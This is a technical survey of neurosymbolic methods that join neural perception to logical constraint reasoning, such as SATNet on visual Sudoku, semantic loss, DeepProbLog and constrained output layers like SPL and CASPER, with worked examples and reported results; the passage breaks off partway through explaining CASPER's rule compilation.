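# Joining neural perception to logical constraint reasoning: SATNet and related systems

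## Perception, logical constraints and the visual Sudoku task

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with logic. Its systems usually have two parts. A neural network turns raw input, such as a video frame or a picture of a handwritten digit, into symbols or probabilities for symbols. A reasoning module then applies constraints, which are rules about which combinations of symbols can occur. In some systems a person writes the constraints in advance, and in others the system learns them from examples. *SATNet* (Wang, Donti and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network layer that learns its constraints. The paper's hardest test of the layer, a Sudoku puzzle whose clues are pictures of handwritten digits, has since become a common benchmark.

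### Why an accurate network can still break a rule

Ordinary training improves each output of a classifier separately, so a network can label most things correctly and still produce labels that contradict each other.

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, measured how often neural networks' predictions break logical rules. They wrote 243 rules for a set of 22 driving videos, for example that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and kept only rules that held for every human label in the set. They then ran six video-recognition networks that were state of the art at the time, and more than 90% of the predictions broke at least one rule. Better recognition did not help much, and one of the more accurate networks broke the rules more often than a less accurate one.

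The problem gets worse as a rule links more outputs. In *CASPER*, Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2026) used a standard image network, ResNet-18, to mark the minimum-weight path across maps from the game Warcraft II. On 12-by-12-tile maps, 62.5% of its paths were connected and reached the goal, compared with 6.4% on 30-by-30-tile maps.

More recent models have the same weakness on Sudoku. *LoopSight* (2026) compares two vision networks that draw the finished board as an image. In its examples, both networks draw recognizable digits, but the weaker one makes errors across several rows and columns. The paper chose these boards for contrast, so they don't show how often the networks fail. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (Orvalho, Alenyà and Manyà, 2026) tests GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken, on 200 Sudoku images. The model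 solved 45 of them when it could revise its answers but received feedback only on whether they were valid.

A conventional solver finished all 200 of those puzzles in a few seconds once it had the digits as symbols. A solver works on statements such as "this cell holds a 3", but an image contains only brightness values. Nobody has a practical list of rules that defines a handwritten 3 in terms of pixels, so people train networks to recognize digits.

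### Clauses, SAT and MAXSAT in one row

A 4 by 4 Sudoku is enough to show what a solver works on. In a row with cells A, B, C and D, each cell must hold a digit from 1 to 4, and no digit may repeat.

One-hot encoding is the usual way to express this in logic. It gives each cell one true/false (Boolean) variable for every possible value, and exactly one of them is true. For example, A3 means "cell A holds a 3". If it does, then A1, A2, A3 and A4 are 0, 0, 1 and 0. The row needs 16 such variables.

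A clause is an "or" of variables, any of which may be negated. The clause (A1 or A2 or A3 or A4) requires cell A to hold at least one digit, and (not A3 or not B3) forbids a 3 in both A and B. A row needs four clauses of the first type, one per cell, and 24 of the second, one for each combination of the four digits and six pairs of cells. Together they force the row to use every digit exactly once, because each of the four cells must hold a digit and no digit can appear twice. A clue is a clause with a single variable, such as (A3).

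SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of assigning true or false to variables so that every clause is true, or showing that no such assignment exists. In *Sudoku as a SAT Problem*, Lynce and Ouaknine encoded the 9 by 9 puzzle using 729 variables and 8,829 clauses, plus one clause per clue. Their programs typically took less than 10 milliseconds per puzzle on a collection of 24,260 very hard puzzles.

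A misread clue can make a SAT problem unsolvable. If a network misreads the second digit of a row and outputs 3, 3, 1 and a blank, the clauses (A3), (B3) and (not A3 or not B3) cannot all be true, so a SAT solver reports that no solution exists. A MAXSAT solver instead looks for an assignment that makes as many clauses true as possible. This example has 31 clauses, 28 for the rules and three for the clues, and the best assignments satisfy 30 of them.

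One of those best assignments, 3 3 1 4, keeps all three clues but breaks a rule of Sudoku. The standard fix is partial MAXSAT, in which hard clauses must hold and the solver satisfies as many soft clauses as it can. Orvalho and colleagues made the rules hard and GPT-5.5's proposed digits soft, then showed the model which of its digits the solver had rejected. That raised its score from 45 boards to 73. In the small row, making the rules hard excludes 3 3 1 4, but 3 2 1 4 and 2 3 1 4 still tie because the clauses contain no information about which 3 the network misread.

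### Loss, gradients and end-to-end training

Neural networks learn by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong their output is. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer, averaged over the examples.

Suppose the correct row is 3 1 4 2, and the network gives the correct digit a probability of 0.3 in cells A and B and 0.9 in cells C and D. The loss is about 0.65. It depends only on the probability of the correct digit, not on how the rest is divided among the other digits. The network's top choices might be 1 3 4 2, which is wrong but legal, or 4 2 4 2, which breaks the row rule twice. The loss is the same in both cases, a small example of the failure in the driving videos.

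The gradient of the loss lists, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss changes when that weight changes. Training repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For this to work, each stage between the weights and the loss must be differentiable, meaning that a small change in its input produces a small, computable change in its output.

A conventional solver does not meet that condition. If the network's probability for a 3 rises from 0.60 to 0.61, its top choice is still 3, so the solver gets the same clue and returns the same board. The board changes only when another digit becomes more probable than 3, and then it changes abruptly. Everywhere else the gradient is zero, so the network cannot learn from errors in the final board.

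End-to-end training uses a single loss on the final answer to adjust every part of the system, with gradients running back through the reasoning module into the neural network. SATNet permits this because it solves a smoothed version of MAXSAT, but this does not guarantee that training will work. Chang, Flokas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* that very deep networks always had well-defined gradients, yet needed careful initialization and other techniques before they would train.

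### The visual Sudoku task

In visual Sudoku, the input is a 9 by 9 board made of 81 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Clue cells show a digit from 1 to 9, and blank cells show a zero. The required output is the completed board in one-hot form, which takes 9 × 81 = 729 Boolean variables.

Wang and colleagues applied a small convolutional network (one that scans an image with learned filters) to each cell. The network passed its probabilities to the SATNet layer, along with a mask marking which variables were clues. The system had no built-in information about rows, columns or boxes.

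The SATNet dataset has 9,000 boards for training and 1,000 for testing. The boards have 36.2 clues on average, and Konathala and colleagues give the range as 31 to 42. That is many more than the minimum, since a Sudoku can have a unique solution with only 17 clues. The RRN dataset is harder, with 17 to 34 clues per board. *Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) reports tests on both datasets. A high score on the SATNet boards alone doesn't show that a system can solve boards with fewer clues.

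The training data can also be grounded, which means it includes the correct digit for every clue image, or ungrounded, which means it labels only the cells to be filled in. The distinction became important after Chang and colleagues found that clue labels had leaked into SATNet's training.

Papers report two main scores. Cell accuracy is the share of single cells that are right, and board accuracy is the share of puzzles with every cell right. The two can differ widely, as when GPT-5.5 got 72.0% of cells right in the test where it solved 22.5% of boards. Board accuracy is more useful here because a board with one wrong digit is not a solution.

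Visual Sudoku is also very sensitive to small reading errors. Wang and colleagues calculated that a digit classifier with 99.2% accuracy would read every clue correctly on 0.992^36.2 = 74.7% of boards, given an average of 36.2 clues per board. They treated this as the best score SATNet could reach, which is reasonable because its layer leaves its input variables unchanged, so a misread clue stays in the answer. A different reasoning module could exceed this score by correcting misread clues.

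Board accuracy also doesn't show which half of the system failed. *Neuro-symbolic Learning Yielding Logical Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) therefore also reports how often the network reads a whole board correctly. With one part of the training method removed, the system read 87.4% of boards correctly but solved none of them, because it had learned to recognize the digits but had not learned the rules.

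Symbol grounding is learning which symbol a perceived thing stands for. This is ordinary digit classification when the data is grounded, but much harder when it isn't. Li and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in the ungrounded case: the network needs correct symbols to train on, and these have to come from the rules, but a system still learning the rules needs correct symbols to learn them from.

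Knowing the rules in advance doesn't remove the difficulty, because Sudoku works equally well with any nine distinct symbols. A finished board is still legal if every 3 is swapped with every 7, so the rules alone can't determine which shape means 3. That information has to come from the labels of the filled-in cells. If the labels are too weak to provide it, a system can learn wrong meanings that satisfy every rule.

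### Three questions that separate the designs

Systems in this field differ in whether their rules are given or learned, what the network passes to the reasoning module, and whether they apply the rules during training, at inference (when the finished system handles new inputs), or both.

Researchers disagree about whether it is worth learning the rules or better to supply them. Mulamba, Mandi and colleagues (2020), in *Hybrid Classification and Reasoning for Image-based Constraint Solving*, argue that Sudoku's rules are easy to write down and its images are hard to read, so only the reading needs learning. Wang and colleagues were aiming at domains where nobody knows the precise structure. Both positions are sensible, but Sudoku is a slightly odd benchmark for rule learning because a perfect set of rules already exists, although it is convenient because anyone can check the result.

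What crosses between the two parts can be hard symbols, meaning one chosen digit per clue, or a full set of probabilities. Mulamba and colleagues compared the two on 3,000 boards from the SATNet dataset, using a digit classifier and a solver with the correct rules:

| Accuracy on single clues | Boards solved from hard symbols | Boards solved from probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 94.75% | 14.67% | 92.33% |
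| 99.384% | 80.1% | 99.5% |

The results in the hard-symbol column are almost exactly what you get by multiplying the per-image accuracies (0.9475^36.2 is about 14%, and 0.99384^36.2 about 80%). With the weaker classifier, 84.43% of the boards had no solution. For the other column, the solver used the same classifiers but looked for the legal board that gave the clue images the highest joint probability, so it could reject a doubtful reading that conflicted with a confident one. These probabilities are the information that was missing from the tie between 3 2 1 4 and 2 3 1 4.

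A variant of the method that also checked that each solution was unique solved 55.43% of boards when the solver could use only the two most likely digits per clue, 86.33% with four, and 92.90% with all nine. The time per board rose from 0.03 to 0.80 seconds, which seems well worth it for a puzzle of this size.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) describes two points at which a rule can act, using the example of an alarm that should sound if there is a burglary or an earthquake. One option is to train separate networks for the alarm, the burglary and the earthquake, and add a penalty to the loss whenever their outputs violate the rule. This makes violations rarer but doesn't prevent them. The other is to train networks only for the burglary and the earthquake and compute the alarm from their outputs, so the rule holds by construction.

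Konathala and colleagues tested their constraint layer separately in training and at inference on the smaller Warcraft maps, and nearly all of the benefit came from inference. A network trained with the layer but run without it produced valid paths 60.5% of the time, no better than the 62.5% for a network that never used the layer. When the layer was added only at inference, every path was valid and 78.3% were minimum-weight paths, compared with 78.7% when the layer was used throughout.

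The main families of systems answer the three questions as follows:

- Loss-based methods, such as Semantic Loss, turn given rules into a training penalty on the network's probabilities and then run the network on its own.
- Probabilistic logic systems, such as DeepProbLog and NeurASP, combine given rules with the network's probabilities, in training and at inference, by weighted model counting: adding up the probabilities of all assignments that satisfy a formula.
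- Constrained output layers, such as CASPER, adjust the network's probabilities so that the final prediction always obeys the given rules, and some can be added after training.
- Solver pipelines, such as the one Mulamba and colleagues built, leave the network's training alone and apply given rules at inference, to either hard symbols or probabilities.
- SATNet and its descendants learn approximate rules as the weights of a differentiable layer, which takes in probabilities and operates both in training and at inference.
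- Explicit rule learners, including the system of Li and colleagues and the one in *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025), learn constraints from examples and use an exact solver at inference, which can correct some misread digits.
- Networks with no logic module, such as the recurrent transformer of Yang and colleagues, have to pick up the rules in their ordinary weights, with no separate reasoner for anything to cross to.

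## Training a network through rules that are given

Suppose a training set contains pairs of handwritten digits, each labeled only with the sum of the two digits. Ordinary cross-entropy can't train a digit classifier on this set because the individual images have no labels. But the rule of addition narrows the possibilities. If the sum is 13, the images show 4 and 9, 5 and 8, or 6 and 7, in either order. In *DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018) used this rule to train a digit classifier with only the sums as labels. Digit addition has since become a standard test for systems with given rules.

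### One pair of images, step by step

Take two images, A and B, that can each show only a 0 or a 1, with the label "sum = 1". The network gives image A a probability of 0.7 for a 0 and 0.3 for a 1. For image B the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. Two assignments fit the label:

- A is 0 and B is 1, with probability 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28
- A is 1 and B is 0, with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18

The satisfying assignments have a total probability of 0.46. Computing this total is called weighted model counting, because logicians call an assignment that satisfies a formula a model of it, and each model is weighted by its probability. The loss is −ln 0.46, or about 0.78.

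To find the gradients, write a for the probability that A is a 1, and b for the probability that B is a 1. The probability of the label is then

P = (1 − a)b + a(1 − b) = a + b − 2ab

and its derivatives are 1 − 2b = 0.2 for a, and 1 − 2a = 0.4 for b. Since the loss is −ln P, its derivatives are −0.2/0.46 ≈ −0.43 and −0.4/0.46 ≈ −0.87. Both are negative, so training raises both a and b. Each image moves toward a 1, and B moves twice as fast.

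Both predictions first move toward 1, even though two 1s add up to 2, because each derivative is computed with the other prediction held fixed. B is probably a 0, which is a reason for A to be a 1. A is even more likely to be a 0, which is a stronger reason for B to be a 1, so b rises faster. Once b passes 0.5, the term 1 − 2b turns negative and A moves back toward 0. If the two predictions can move independently, in steps of size 1 on their log-odds, a climbs from 0.30 to about 0.33 in three steps and then falls.

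In practice one network reads both images, and thousands of other pairs affect its weights too. Pairs with a sum of 0 or 2 are especially useful because each has only one explanation. If every pair had a sum of 1, the network could learn to mistake each digit for the other and still fit every label, which is an example of a reasoning shortcut.

### Semantic loss

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, turned this calculation into a general training penalty. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a constraint holds. For a constraint α on Boolean variables with predicted probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the sum below runs over all assignments that satisfy α:

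semantic loss = −log Σ [ Π pᵢ (for variables that are true) × Π (1 − pᵢ) (for variables that are false) ]

Xu and colleagues proved that this loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets a short list of requirements. For example, making a constraint stricter must never lower the loss, and a definite output that satisfies the constraint must have a loss of zero. Two ways of writing the same rule therefore always give the same loss.

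Training adds the semantic loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual loss. In the simplest case, the semantic loss needs no labels, because even an unlabelled digit must belong to exactly one class. With 100 MNIST images labelled and the rest unlabelled, this rule raised a network's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. Most of the gain probably came from making the network's predictions more confident, since penalizing uncertain predictions without using any logic reached 96.3%. When all the images were labelled, the rule made no real difference.

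Rules that link many outputs are a better test of semantic loss. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to mark the shortest path on a 4 by 4 grid with some edges removed. Semantic loss raised the share of outputs that were valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were exactly right from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on single edges, which ordinary training rewards, fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.1%.

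### Exact counting in DeepProbLog and NeurASP

Semantic loss works on a fixed list of true/false variables. *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024) contrasts this with DeepProbLog, which uses first-order logic, so one rule can cover any number of objects. A single line defines addition for every pair of images: the sum is Z if the first image shows X, the second shows Y, and Z = X + Y. DeepProbLog extends ProbLog, a language in which facts have probabilities, by letting a neural network supply those probabilities.

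For the label "sum = 1", DeepProbLog would proceed as follows:

1. It finds every instance of the rules that matters for this label, and runs the network on both images.
2. It rewrites those instances as a formula without variables, (A0 and B1) or (A1 and B0), where A0 means "image A shows a 0".
3. It compiles the formula into a circuit of "and" and "or" nodes. The inputs to an "and" node share no variables, so their probabilities multiply. The inputs to an "or" node can never both be true, so their probabilities add.
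4. It works upward through the circuit and gets 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46.

Each node carries a derivative alongside its probability. When the derivative is taken with respect to b, the first branch of the circuit has the pair (0.28, 0.7) and the second has (0.18, −0.3). Adding them gives (0.46, 0.4), and the 0.4 matches the derivative above. Ordinary backpropagation then continues from the circuit into the network's weights.

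On pairs of full MNIST digits, DeepProbLog learned faster and became more accurate than a plain network that classified each pair into one of 19 possible sums. It could also add three-digit numbers after training only on single digits, because this required a new rule but no new training. Manhaeve and colleagues also wrote a sorting program in which a network learned from examples when to swap two numbers. The trained program sorted lists of 64 numbers perfectly. Learning when to swap took 11 seconds with training lists of two numbers and 245 seconds with lists of six, an early sign that exact counting needs much more computation as problems grow.

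*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) instead uses answer set programming, a rule language that makes it easy to express defaults, counts and optimization. NeurASP uses a solver to list every solution that fits the label, and builds no circuit. Each solution pushes the network toward the digits it contains. For image A in the example, the solution with A = 1 pushes with strength 0.6, the probability that B is a 0, and the solution with A = 0 pushes the opposite way with strength 0.4. Dividing the difference by 0.46 gives 0.43, as before. On digit addition, NeurASP matched DeepProbLog's accuracy in much less time. Yang and colleagues expect the opposite result on some other problems, and they call their enumeration naive.

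They also trained a network to solve Sudoku puzzles given as text. With 63,000 examples, ordinary training solved 29.1% of test boards. Training with the rules raised this to 66.5%, even though the finished network ran without them.

Yang and colleagues' shortest-path results are more mixed. They used the dataset and network design from the semantic loss experiments, but their network trained without rules got 22.4% of grids exactly right, compared with the 5.6% that Xu and colleagues reported. Requiring a simple path, as Xu and colleagues did, raised the score to 28.9%. The final scores in the two papers agree, but the benefit of the rule looks far smaller against the stronger baseline. Adding rules about connectedness and path length raised the score to 40.1%, but adding one more, against using the removed edges, lowered it to 22.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that this rule was hard for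 the network to generalize because the removed edges differ from one example to the next.

### Why exact counting is hard

Counting a formula's solutions is at least as hard as SAT, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when the count is above zero. Weighted model counting is at least as hard as counting solutions. If every variable has a probability of 0.5, each assignment of n variables has weight 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying the weighted count by 2ⁿ gives the number of solutions. Problems at least as hard as counting a formula's solutions are called #P-hard. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. If every clause has only two variables, a program can quickly find a satisfying assignment if one exists, but counting all of them is still #P-hard.

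van Krieken, Thanapalasingam and colleagues (2022), in *A-NeSI*, illustrate the growth with addition. There are 6 ways to get 13 from two digits and 64 ways to get 135 from two two-digit numbers, and each further digit multiplies the options by about ten. For two 15-digit numbers, listing them all would mean going through around 10¹⁵ possibilities for each training example.

Circuits often help a great deal, because a program can compile a rule into a circuit once and then evaluate it in time proportional to the circuit's size. For some rules, though, the circuit is exponentially large.

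This applies to the worst case, and addition is not a hard case. A short program can find the exact probabilities for a sum of 1,024 digits by adding one digit at a time and storing the probability of each possible running total. There are never more than 9,217 of these totals. General-purpose systems do poorly on long sums because they don't use this structure.

### Abductive learning and fuzzy logic

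Abductive learning chooses one assignment instead of summing over all of them. As Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, the network first picks the symbols it finds most likely. If these contradict the label, a solver looks for the closest set of symbols that fits both the rules and the label. The network then trains on the corrected symbols as if a person had supplied them.

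In the example, the network's top choices are 0 and 0, which sum to 0. Changing either digit to 1 fixes the sum, so a distance based only on the number of changed digits gives a tie. A distance based on the network's probabilities would select A = 0 and B = 1, because 0.28 is more than 0.18. Training then moves the prediction for image A toward 0 immediately, whereas exact counting first moved it toward 1.

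The solver can be any conventional program, because no gradient has to pass through it. However, the network trains on a guess as if it were certain, so a wrong early guess makes it more confident in the mistake when the next round starts. Marconato and colleagues note that abductive learning and fuzzy logic are both more likely than exact counting to get stuck in a poor solution.

Fuzzy logic replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. Logic Tensor Networks are the best-known system of this type. By default they use a product version, in which "x and y" is xy, "x or y" is x + y − xy, and "not x" is 1 − x. The training loss is one minus the degree to which the rules hold, and it takes little computation for almost any formula.

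However, the result depends on how the rule is written. For the formula (A0 and B1) or (A1 and B0), product logic gives 0.28 + 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.41. The equivalent formula (A1 or B1) and not (A1 and B1), which says that at least one image is a 1 but not both, gives 0.58 × 0.88 = 0.51. The true probability is 0.46 for either formula. The first result is too low because fuzzy "or" subtracts 0.05 for overlap between two cases that exclude each other.

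A difference of this size may not matter much, since both versions still push the prediction for each image in the same direction as exact counting does. With other rules, though, the difference can prevent learning. When Xu and colleagues tried fuzzy versions of the rule that an image shows exactly one digit, one encoding always had the value 1 and another stayed within 0.01 of it, so neither gave the network anything to learn from.

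### Scallop, A-NeSI and CTSketch

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) still counts but drops the less likely terms. Its rule language, also called Scallop, extends Datalog, a logic language from database research. It can record which combinations of facts prove each conclusion and keep only the k most probable proofs, with k = 1 by default. In the example, the default keeps the proof worth 0.28 and drops the one worth 0.18, so the prediction for image A moves toward 0, as it did in abductive learning. With k = 2 the answer is exact again. Scallop loses the contribution of the proofs it drops, which matters most early in training, when the network's predictions give little basis for preferring one proof to another.

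Li, Huang and Naik tested Scallop on a simple maze game shown as images. A network identified what was in each cell, and Scallop applied a few rules to find a safe path to the goal. The only feedback was whether a game ended in success. After 50 games the system won 99.4% of the time, compared with 84.9% for a standard reinforcement learning network after 50,000 games. The system needed far less data, but the standard network also had to discover the rules of movement that Scallop received in advance.

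A-NeSI trains a second neural network to imitate the counting:

1. It looks at the probabilities the digit classifier is currently producing and fits a distribution to them, called a prior.
2. It draws made-up probabilities from the prior, draws digits from those probabilities, and adds the digits using the real rule.
3. The second network learns to predict the sum from the made-up probabilities.
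4. The digit classifier learns from the real labels, with gradients passing back through the second network.

The second and third steps need no images, so the system can generate as much training data for them as needed. It also predicts the answer one digit at a time, so adding two 15-digit numbers takes 152 outputs instead of one for each of about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible sums. Van Krieken and colleagues could train on sums of that length, while competing systems stopped at four digits. However, errors in the second network bias the gradients. The method also depends on a suitable prior, which *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) lists as a significant limitation.

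*CTSketch* (Choi, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2025) stores the rule as a table of answers and then shrinks the table. A single table for the sum of n digits would need 10ⁿ entries, so the user splits the task into a tree that adds the digits in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. For 1,024 digits, the tree has ten layers, and the final table still has 4,609 rows and 4,609 columns, or about 21 million entries. But each entry is its row number plus its column number, so a standard matrix decomposition can reproduce the table from about 18,000 numbers.

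For large sums, CTSketch computes an expected value at each step instead of exact probabilities. The expected sum in the example is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, and training raises both terms equally until they total 1. Two images at 0.5 each meet that target as well as a confident 0 and a confident 1, so the network has to learn the difference from other pairs. Choi and colleagues prove a limit on the error that compression causes, but that limit applies to a fully rebuilt table, which is not quite what CTSketch uses in training.

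Too much compression can also stop the network from learning. On handwritten arithmetic formulas, where the full table has about 105 million entries, the network reached 95% accuracy in 70 minutes with a moderately compressed table. With the uncompressed table it was at about 80% after 90 minutes, and with the most compressed table it never learned properly.

Choi and colleagues compared the three systems on sums of up to 1,024 digits, with 5,000 training examples for each length. The table gives the percentage of sums that were exactly right. The last row is the chance that a classifier with 99% accuracy reads every digit correctly.

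| Digits in the sum | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scallop | 88.9 | 8.4 | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| A-NeSI | 93.5 | 17.1 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| CTSketch | 92.2 | 83.8 | 47.1 | 7.8 | 2.7 |
| All digits read at 99% accuracy | 96.1 | 85.2 | 52.6 | 7.6 | 0.003 |

CTSketch's network learned to read 93.7% of single digits correctly when trained only on totals of 1,024 digits, although CTSketch scored only 2.7% on these longest sums. A-NeSI scored 1.2%, but its network had learned much less and read only 17.9% of digits correctly.

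The comparison favors CTSketch in that its user supplies the tree that makes long sums easy. Choi and colleagues say that finding such a split may be difficult or impossible for complex tasks. A-NeSI also does much better with more informative labels. When each digit of the answer was a separate label, it got 76.8% of sums of two 15-digit numbers right, slightly ahead of CTSketch's 74.8%, though each pass through the data took 53 seconds instead of 1.7.

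Approximation can also matter after training. Konathala and colleagues, who built CASPER, classify all three systems as not guaranteeing that their outputs satisfy the constraints, although A-NeSI has an optional step that removes impossible choices.

### A common foundation

These systems are difficult to compare because they usually differ in several ways at once. The two baselines on the shortest-path task show how misleading such comparisons can be. DeepLog, from Derkinderen and colleagues, is an attempt to give these systems a shared foundation. It is a layer between languages such as DeepProbLog, in which people write rules, and the arithmetic that a computer carries out.

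It starts from a general formula that multiplies a score for whether the rule holds by a score for how plausible the assignment is, then adds up these products over all assignments. With true/false logic and the network's probabilities, this is weighted model counting, and the example again gives 0.46. Replacing true/false logic with fuzzy logic produces a different type of system, while the rest of the model stays the same. The software turns each version into a circuit that runs on a graphics processor.

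Derkinderen and colleagues used DeepLog to compare fuzzy logics with probabilistic ones, and rules built into the model with rules in the loss. They also compared DeepLog with an existing system that runs on a CPU. Controlled comparisons like these seem more useful than another system with its own benchmark scores. Someone still has to write the rules for DeepLog.

### Rules written by language models

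*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can turn English descriptions of rules into logical formulas. Its benchmark has 18 tasks, including digit addition, Sudoku, Warcraft maps and the driving rules from *ROAD-R*.

Each formula was graded by counting the assignments that satisfied the model's version, the expert's version, or both. The score, F1, is 1 if the two versions allow the same assignments, and it falls if the model's version allows invalid ones or excludes valid ones. The best model, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 0.79 across prompts and output formats, while two of the eleven models scored below 0.1. More detailed descriptions raised the average over all models from 0.33 to 0.46. Models averaged 0.58 when they wrote Python code for a constraint library called CPMpy, but only 0.36 when they wrote clauses in the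 format that SAT solvers read.

Bortolotti and colleagues then took three of the language models, gave them the most successful prompt and format, and used their formulas to train neural networks. An output layer gave zero probability to any answer that the formula ruled out. The formulas from gpt-oss-120b worked on all 18 tasks, and 16 of them were logically equivalent to the expert's. One of the two smaller models failed to produce a usable formula on 6 tasks, and the other failed on 7. Where a formula worked, the trained network's F1 score was on average within 0.03 of the score with the expert's rules.

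Formulas that allowed too many assignments did little damage. For the Warcraft maps, gpt-oss-120b's formula allowed 1.75 times as many assignments as it should have, and the trained network's score fell by only 0.03. The network can learn from the data to avoid the extra assignments, but it can never predict one that the formula forbids. On another task, a small model's formula excluded 98% of the valid assignments, and the network's score fell by 0.11.

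Small differences in these scores are hard to interpret. The network's score dropped by 0.09 on the driving task, where gpt-oss-120b's formula was wrong, but it also dropped by 0.09 on a task where the formula was equivalent to the expert's, so some of the variation must come from something other than the meaning of the rules.

The study covered only open-weight models with up to 117 billion parameters, so it doesn't show what the strongest current models can do. The prompts also listed every variable and its meaning, so a person still had to decide which things in the images the rules should be about.

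## Making outputs obey rules that are given

A penalty in the loss makes a network break a rule less often, but the trained network can still break it. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022), Ahmed, Teso and colleagues found that training with such a penalty, semantic loss, raised the share of valid paths on 12-by-12 Warcraft maps only from 56.9% to 61.2%. To prevent all violations, a system has to apply the rule every time it produces an answer.

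### Semantic Probabilistic Layers

The output layer that Ahmed and colleagues designed, called a Semantic Probabilistic Layer or SPL, removes every illegal output and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input and y is a complete output, such as a whole path. The network gives y the probability q, and c is 1 if y satisfies the rules and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the total of q × c over all possible outputs, so dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

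In the earlier example with two images, suppose the rule is that exactly one of them shows a 1. The network's probabilities are 0.42 for two 0s, 0.28 for a 0 and then a 1, 0.18 for a 1 and then a 0, and 0.12 for two 1s. The most probable output, two 0s, breaks the rule. Multiplying by c removes the two illegal outputs, and Z is 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46, the same weighted model count as before. Dividing by Z gives the two legal outputs probabilities of 0.61 and 0.39. Semantic loss uses Z only in training, to push it toward 1, whereas SPL divides by Z in both training and inference.

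The layer avoids listing every output by compiling the rules into a circuit, as DeepProbLog does, and representing q as a second circuit that splits the variables in the same way. It can then compute Z in time proportional to the product of the two circuits' sizes. The second circuit can also mix several sets of independent predictions, with weights that depend on the input. This helps when two different outputs are both plausible, such as two routes around a lake, because a tile-by-tile average would match neither.

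With SPL, the network produced a valid path on every 12-by-12 map, and 78.2% of its paths matched the correct one exactly, compared with 59.4% for semantic loss. Accuracy on individual labels fell from 97.7% to 96.3%.

Ahmed and colleagues also trained a network to predict how people rank four types of sushi, given their ranking of six others. Without the rules, only 2.7% of its outputs were valid rankings. With SPL, all of them were valid, but only 20.8% were correct, which is still better than the roughly 4% expected from choosing at random among the 24 possible rankings.

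### Adjusting one score at a time

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) adds a layer on top of a network to make its labels consistent with a restricted class of rules. *CCN+* (Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) extends this to any rule that combines true/false variables with "and", "or" and "not".

These layers keep each score within a range that the other scores allow. For instance, if a traffic light can't be red and green at once, the score for green can be no higher than one minus the score for red. If a network gives red 0.8 and green 0.7, the layer lowers green to 0.2. CCN+ also adapts the loss to the new layer so that the network learns to use the rules.

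*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) describes a software package that builds layers of this type from a text file with one clause per line. Users can include the layer in training or apply it to the outputs of a finished network, which is useful if they can't change the network itself. On the ROAD-R driving videos, including the layer in training raised mean average precision, a detection score between 0 and 1, from 0.288 to 0.303. The corrected outputs satisfy all 243 rules, but a score of 0.303 means the detector still misses or mislabels a lot.

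CCN+ relies on one-hot encoding, which becomes inefficient when a variable has many possible values. Konathala and colleagues' CASPER layer works with such variables directly.

### How CASPER picks legal values

Konathala and colleagues give an example in which the rules require a shape to be yellow, but the network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colors 0.5 and 0.2. CASPER looks for the nearest distribution, by squared distance, in which yellow has the highest probability. It splits the combined probability of yellow and the most probable color equally between them, then gives yellow a small margin, here 0.01. The distribution (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) becomes (0.405, 0.395, 0.2).

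If the rules allow several values, the nearest suitable distribution always favors the allowed value to which the network gave the highest probability. With more than one variable, CASPER works through them in an order that the user chooses, and each choice limits the values available to later variables. For the final answer, this is equivalent to giving each variable in turn its most probable value among those still allowed.

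The result can depend on the order. In the two-image example, starting with image A gives A = 0, which forces B = 1. This is the more likely of the two legal outputs, with a probability of 0.28 before rescaling. Starting with image B gives B = 0, which forces A = 1, and the probability is only 0.18. SPL compares whole outputs instead, although its more flexible versions find the most likely one only approximately.

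Choosing values in order could also lead to a dead end. Suppose that three images, A, B and C, each show a 0 or a 1, and that C must differ from both A and B. If CASPER chose 0 for A and 1 for B, no value would be left for C. To prevent this, CASPER compiles the rules in advance, working backward from the last variable:

1. It collects the clauses that mention C. Two of them are (A is 1, or C is 1) and (B is 0, or C is 0).
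2. It looks for clauses that make conflicting demands on C. Since C can't be both 1 and 0, at least one of these two clauses has to be true because of its other half.
3. It joins the other halves into a new clause, (A is 1, or B is 0), which forbids the dead end. The mirror-image pair of clauses gives (A is 0, or B is 1), so A and B must be equal.
4. It moves on to B and repeats the process with the clauses that remain.

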